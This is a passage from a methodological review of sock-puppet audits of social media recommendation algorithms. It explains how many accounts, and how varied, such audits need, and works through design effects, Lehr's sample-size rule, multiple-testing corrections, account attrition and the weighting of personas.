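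Ibrahim and colleagues found a Republican skew on TikTok in the United States in 2024, but Pecher and colleagues found mostly anti-Trump videos there in January 2026. This apparent change of direction could have any of these causes. American firms took control of TikTok's US business that January, and the business has updated its algorithms, according to a Justice Department statement reported in The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026). Trump was also president by then, so people may have been posting more criticism of him.

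The methods differed as well. Ibrahim and colleagues used phones and showed each account videos from one party's channels, while Pecher and colleagues used the website and searched for phrases such as "Donald Trump controversies". Running both designs in the same week would show how much the method matters. To separate the other two causes, researchers would need a record of the political videos available in each period and the dates on which TikTok changed its system.

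## How many accounts, and how varied, a credible audit needs

The precision of an audit's results usually depends more on the number of separate accounts, and how much those accounts differ, than on the number of posts collected. The post count, which researchers often use to describe an audit, is therefore a poor guide to precision.

### Why the account is usually the unit that counts

The posts in an account's feed all depend on the same follows, history and predictions about what the user likes. Ten thousand posts from one account therefore describe that feed precisely but provide little information about other feeds. Researchers also assign whatever they are testing, such as a displayed age or a set of partisan videos, to whole accounts rather than to single posts.

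Medical researchers face the same problem when they randomly assign whole clinics instead of individual patients, because patients at one clinic tend to have similar results. They correct for it with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, such as a clinic or an account, and ρ (the intracluster correlation) measures how alike observations in the same cluster are. Dividing the total number of observations by D gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. In an example from *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, a correlation of 0.019 with 50 referrals per medical practice gives a D of 1.93, so the trial needs almost twice as many patients. If ρ is 1, all observations in a cluster are the same, and each cluster contributes a single data point, as Rethinking Clinical Trials'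 *Intraclass Correlation* explains.

Morosini and colleagues collected more than 200,000 posts from 826 accounts, or about 242 per account. If we assume a correlation of 0.05 within accounts, the design effect D is 1 + 241 × 0.05 = 13.05, and the posts carry about as much information as 15,300 independent ones. Collecting twice as many posts from the same accounts would raise this only to about 15,900, while using twice as many accounts, with the same number of posts from each, would double it. Ye and colleagues collected 9.79 million tweets, but from only 120 accounts. Under the same assumption, those tweets are equivalent to about 2,400 independent ones, less than a sixth of the figure for the smaller collection.

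The real correlation will vary with the platform and the topic, and auditors can estimate it from their own data. A simpler precaution is to calculate one figure per account and analyse those figures, as Morosini and colleagues did for amplification. But the account isn't always the right unit. An audit that measures which authors gain visibility, as Efstratiou and colleagues' did, also needs many authors.

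### The limits of 14 personas

Accounts that share a persona are also alike, because the same language model reacts to posts using the same persona description. Morosini and colleagues had about 59 accounts for each of their 14 personas. If the correlation between accounts with the same persona were 0.2 (another assumption), the 826 accounts would provide as much information as about 66 unrelated ones. Adding more accounts with the same personas could never raise that figure above 70.

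Their confidence intervals for amplification allow for this. The researchers repeatedly drew 14 personas at random from the original 14, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the result each time. But this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few personas, and only six leaned right. For a simple average of six values, a standard interval that allows for the small number is about 1.4 times as wide as one from this method. If the interval were widened by roughly that much, the 8.7% rise in political posts for right-leaning accounts (published interval 2.1% to 17.8%) would no longer be clearly different from zero.

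The mix of personas also limits the results. Four of the eight left-leaning personas belonged to Pew's "Outsider Left", a young group that makes up 10% of the public and has little enthusiasm for the Democratic Party. None belonged to the "Stressed Sideliners", who take little part in politics and make up 15% of adults, and none was over 64. The findings for left-leaning accounts may not apply to older, loyal Democrats. Morosini and colleagues suggest using hundreds of personas in future.

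### How many accounts each group needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing two groups:

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

Here n is the number of accounts in each group, s is the standard deviation between accounts (roughly, how far a typical account is from its group's average), and d is the smallest difference the audit should be able to detect. With n accounts in each group, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

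Suppose the share of right-leaning posts has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between accounts in the same group. To detect a difference of 5 points between groups, an audit needs 16 × (10/5)² = 64 accounts per group. To detect 2.5 points it needs 256, since halving the difference quadruples the number. The smallest difference an audit can detect is 4s/√n, where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of accounts per group. With 20 accounts per group, the number Morosini and colleagues planned for each persona in each condition, this audit could detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

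A small audit may get a significant result by luck, but that result will probably exaggerate the effect. If the true difference were 5 points, an audit with 20 accounts per group would find a significant difference only about a third of the time, when its estimate happened to exceed about 6 points.

Comparing two feeds from the same accounts takes fewer accounts, because each account serves as its own control. Lehr's rule then uses 8 instead of 16. If the gap between the feeds has a standard deviation of 10 points across accounts, 32 accounts in total are enough to detect an average gap of 5 points.

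Auditors can estimate s by running identical accounts in a pilot. Chandio and colleagues ran at least eight synchronised crawls of YouTube for each feature they tested, partly in case the platform was trying out a change on some users. If a platform tests a new ranking on one account in ten, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight accounts gets it. With only one or two accounts per group, auditors could easily mistake such a test for a difference between the groups.

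### Multiple tests and lost accounts

At the 5% level, a test has a one-in-20 chance of showing a difference when none exists. With 18 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Morosini and colleagues ran 18 tests on the average effects of age, gender and location, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

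The correction uses each result's p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as large if there were no real effect. Researchers rank the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/18 = 0.0028, the next with 0.05 × 2/18 = 0.0056, and so on. The two smallest in this audit were 0.024 and 0.031, both above their thresholds.

Stricter tests require more accounts. An auditor who plans five comparisons could test each at the 1% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. For that level Lehr gives a factor of 23.5 instead of 16, so detecting a 5-point difference would take 94 accounts per group instead of 64. Auditors also have to count every test they ran, so someone who tries three measures of similarity and reports only the most striking one has to count all three.

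Audits also lose accounts to bans and technical faults. In Ibrahim and colleagues' TikTok audit, 323 of 567 runs were usable. At that rate, an auditor who needs 64 usable accounts per group should start with about 113 per group.

Adding accounts doesn't correct the bias that arises when account losses depend on what the audit is measuring. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the accounts get 20% political content and half get 40%, for an average of 30%. If the platform bans half of the accounts that get 40% in one group, that group's average falls to 26.7%, creating a false gap of 3.3 percentage points between the groups.

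Mosnar and colleagues found that a TikTok audit can lose more accounts from some groups than from others. Most of the accounts that TikTok banned after their audit had only watched videos, without liking any or following anyone. The researchers suspected that the bans were caused by their proxy servers, some of which were not in the country the provider had stated. Auditors should report how many accounts each group lost and when, and compare the early feeds of lost and surviving accounts.

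### Variety along separate dimensions

An audit's results apply only to the kinds of accounts it used. The table lists eight ways accounts or audits can differ, with an example of why each matters.

| Dimension | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Ideology | On X, accounts that followed nobody saw more right-leaning than left-leaning authors, while balanced accounts saw a roughly even mix |
| Interests | Cooking videos displaced most flat-earth, vaccine and climate videos on TikTok |
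| Behaviour | Watching TikTok videos four times over affected later recommendations much more than watching them once or twice |
| Age of account | On X, amplification of posts by widely followed authors was 14.5% on the first day and 3.3% over the first week |
| Device | TikTok's records lacked most of the likes and follows that audit accounts made on its website |
| Country | TikTok feeds in the United States resembled one another much more than they resembled feeds in France, Romania or Ukraine |
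| Language | Hashtags in another alphabet may have made Ukrainian feeds look more different than they were |
| Time | Meta's emergency measures changed Facebook's feed during the 2020 election |

Testing every combination is impractical, because eight dimensions with three settings each have 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, which would take about 420,000 accounts at 64 per combination. But auditors can use each account in several comparisons. With 128 accounts, they can run half on phones and half on the website, independently split them equally between new and year-old accounts, and do the same for other dimensions. Each comparison then has 64 accounts on each side, provided the analysis adjusts for the other dimensions. Detecting whether one dimension changes the effect of another takes about four times as many accounts as detecting an effect of the same size from a single dimension.

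Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, tested whether Facebook and Google were wrongly blocking ordinary advertisements as political before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their software generated ads that varied in subject, apparent political leaning and location. They planned about 20 ads for each combination, or 240 for each main comparison. Facebook allowed 99% of ads for products but only 89% of those for national parks and Veterans Day events. Only seven people posted the 477 ads, so the study could show much less about whether it mattered who posted them.

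### Opposite effects and weighted averages

Opposite effects can cancel out between political groups as well as between personas. Suppose an algorithmic feed shows left-leaning users 4 percentage points more toxic content than the chronological feed does, and right-leaning users 4 points less. An audit with equal numbers of both would find an average effect of zero.

In Morosini and colleagues' audit, the algorithmic feed amplified posts by authors with above-median follower counts by only 3.4% on average, which was not statistically significant. But it amplified them by 38.4% for right-leaning accounts and reduced them by 11.0% for left-leaning ones.

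The average also depends on who uses the platform. If 70% of users lean left, the average effect in the invented example is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = +1.6 points. If only 30% do, it is −1.6 points. Auditors can weight by viewing time instead of by number of users. If 70% of users lean left but account for only half of the viewing time, the average effect is +1.6 points when weighted by users and zero when weighted by viewing time.

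Weighting an audit's personas to match a platform's users requires accurate data about those users. Morosini and colleagues used rates of Twitter use to decide how many personas of each age to create. They put these rates at 84% for people aged 18 to 29 and 45% for those aged 65 and over, which is implausibly high for Twitter alone and looks more like figures for social media in general. If they are, Twitter's users are probably younger than the weights imply.

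Weighting can't make up for having no accounts that represent a type of user. It can also make a result fragile, because if five accounts stand for half of all users, those five will largely determine the average.

### From eight accounts to 100,000

Early audits of Twitter were very small. Bandy and Diakopoulos used eight sock puppets in a 2021 study, according to Xiao and colleagues. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes another eight-account audit, by Bartley and colleagues, which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured recent and popular posts. With four accounts on each side and the standard deviation of 10 points assumed above, an audit can reliably detect only differences of 20 points or more. Eight accounts may be enough to find a large effect that is similar for all users, but they are too few to compare types of user well, because one unusual account makes up a quarter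 of its group.

Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 sock puppets on YouTube, about 20,000 in each of five political groups. By the same calculation, they could detect differences of less than 0.3 points, so even trivial differences could be statistically significant. But the accounts' behavior differed only in the politics of the videos they first watched.

Accounts with mixed viewing histories can reveal a political lean that accounts with one-sided histories would miss, however many are used. In a small extra test, Haroon and colleagues trained over thirty accounts on a balanced mixture of 40% very-left, 20% centrist and 40% very-right videos. YouTube's homepage recommendations to these accounts leaned heavily to the right.

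Duskin and colleagues varied whom their accounts followed and kept the accounts' other behaviour the same. Twitter's restrictions left gaps in the data for two accounts, leaving 18. These were enough to show the large effect of the follow network, but too few to settle whether the algorithmic feed showed more rumours to politically neutral accounts. With four groups of 30 accounts, Ye and colleagues could detect differences of about 7 points under the same assumption. The groups that followed nobody or a balanced mix let them separate X's default recommendations from its response to partisan follows.

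For most questions about political skew, a few hundred accounts spread across many types of user would be more informative than 100,000 accounts of five types.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. This makes it harder for them to pick whichever measure gives the most striking result. Matias and colleagues published their analysis code in advance, after simulating thousands of possible audits to choose the number of ads. Preregistration can't fix a poor design, and auditors still have to change their plans when a platform changes. When they do, they should report what they changed and why.

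Sharing code takes some time but can save other researchers much more. Mosnar and colleagues' repeat study took nine person-months, partly because code was missing. The team also wants auditors to publish the recommended items, since nobody can recalculate the results without them. Platforms could use published code to recognise audit accounts, which is a reason to release it after an audit rather than during one.

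Repeated audits would show whether findings last, but their scripts need constant maintenance because platforms keep changing their web pages. Haroon and colleagues built a website that automatically publishes daily YouTube recommendations for left-leaning, moderate and right-leaning sock puppets, so others can track changes.

Auditing several platforms multiplies the work, because each needs its own scripts and definition of comparable behaviour. If 128 accounts each browse for an hour a day over 15 days, they browse for 1,920 hours in total. Doing this on three platforms four times a year would take about 23,000 hours.

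Even a well-funded audit can't cover every path through YouTube's recommendations. Chandio and colleagues found at least 40 recommendations beside each video, which makes about ten quadrillion (40¹⁰) possible ten-step paths. Each path needs its own account, because watching a video changes what YouTube recommends next. The researchers sampled five paths from each starting point.

Meßmer and Degeling warn that some recommender systems may detect sock puppets and treat them differently from real users. Adding more sock puppets wouldn't remove this bias. If it shifts every simulated account's feed by 3 points, an audit with 10,000 accounts will have little random error but still be off by 3 points. To check for this, auditors could collect feeds from a few hundred volunteers, build simulated accounts with similar follows and habits, and compare the two sets of feeds. Hosseinmardi and colleagues'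 counterfactual bots, which copied 125 real viewing histories, came close to this design.

Recruiting volunteers is expensive, and their data needs protection. A cheaper check is to request the platform's records of the audit accounts, as Mosnar and colleagues did when they discovered the missing likes and follows.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

How much evidence an audit needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. The minimums below are a judgement based on the strengths and failures of existing audits. The figure of 64 accounts assumes a standard deviation of 10 points.

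| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The system sometimes recommends this kind of content | Saved recommendations from a few accounts, with the accounts' full histories |
| Two types of account get different feeds | Several identical accounts of each type, running at the same time, with enough in each group to detect the difference (about 64 for 5 points) and an analysis by account |
| The system responds to a user's age, gender or location | Random assignment of that detail to accounts with the same behaviour, enough accounts in each group, and a correction for multiple tests |
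| The algorithmic feed amplifies this content for users in general | Both feeds from dozens of types of user, separate results for each type, and weights that match the platform's real users |
| The system favours one political side | Matched accounts and seed channels on both sides, labels checked separately for each side, and comparisons with the supply of content and with engagement |
| Feeds become narrower or more extreme with use | Records from the same accounts over several weeks, and control accounts over the same period |
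| The algorithm has changed since an earlier audit | A repeat of the earlier design, records of the content available both times, and the platform's dated versions of its system |
| The public sees a certain amount of misinformation | Feeds or platform records from a representative sample of real users |
| The feed changes people's opinions | Random assignment of real people to different feeds, and surveys that measure their opinions afterwards |
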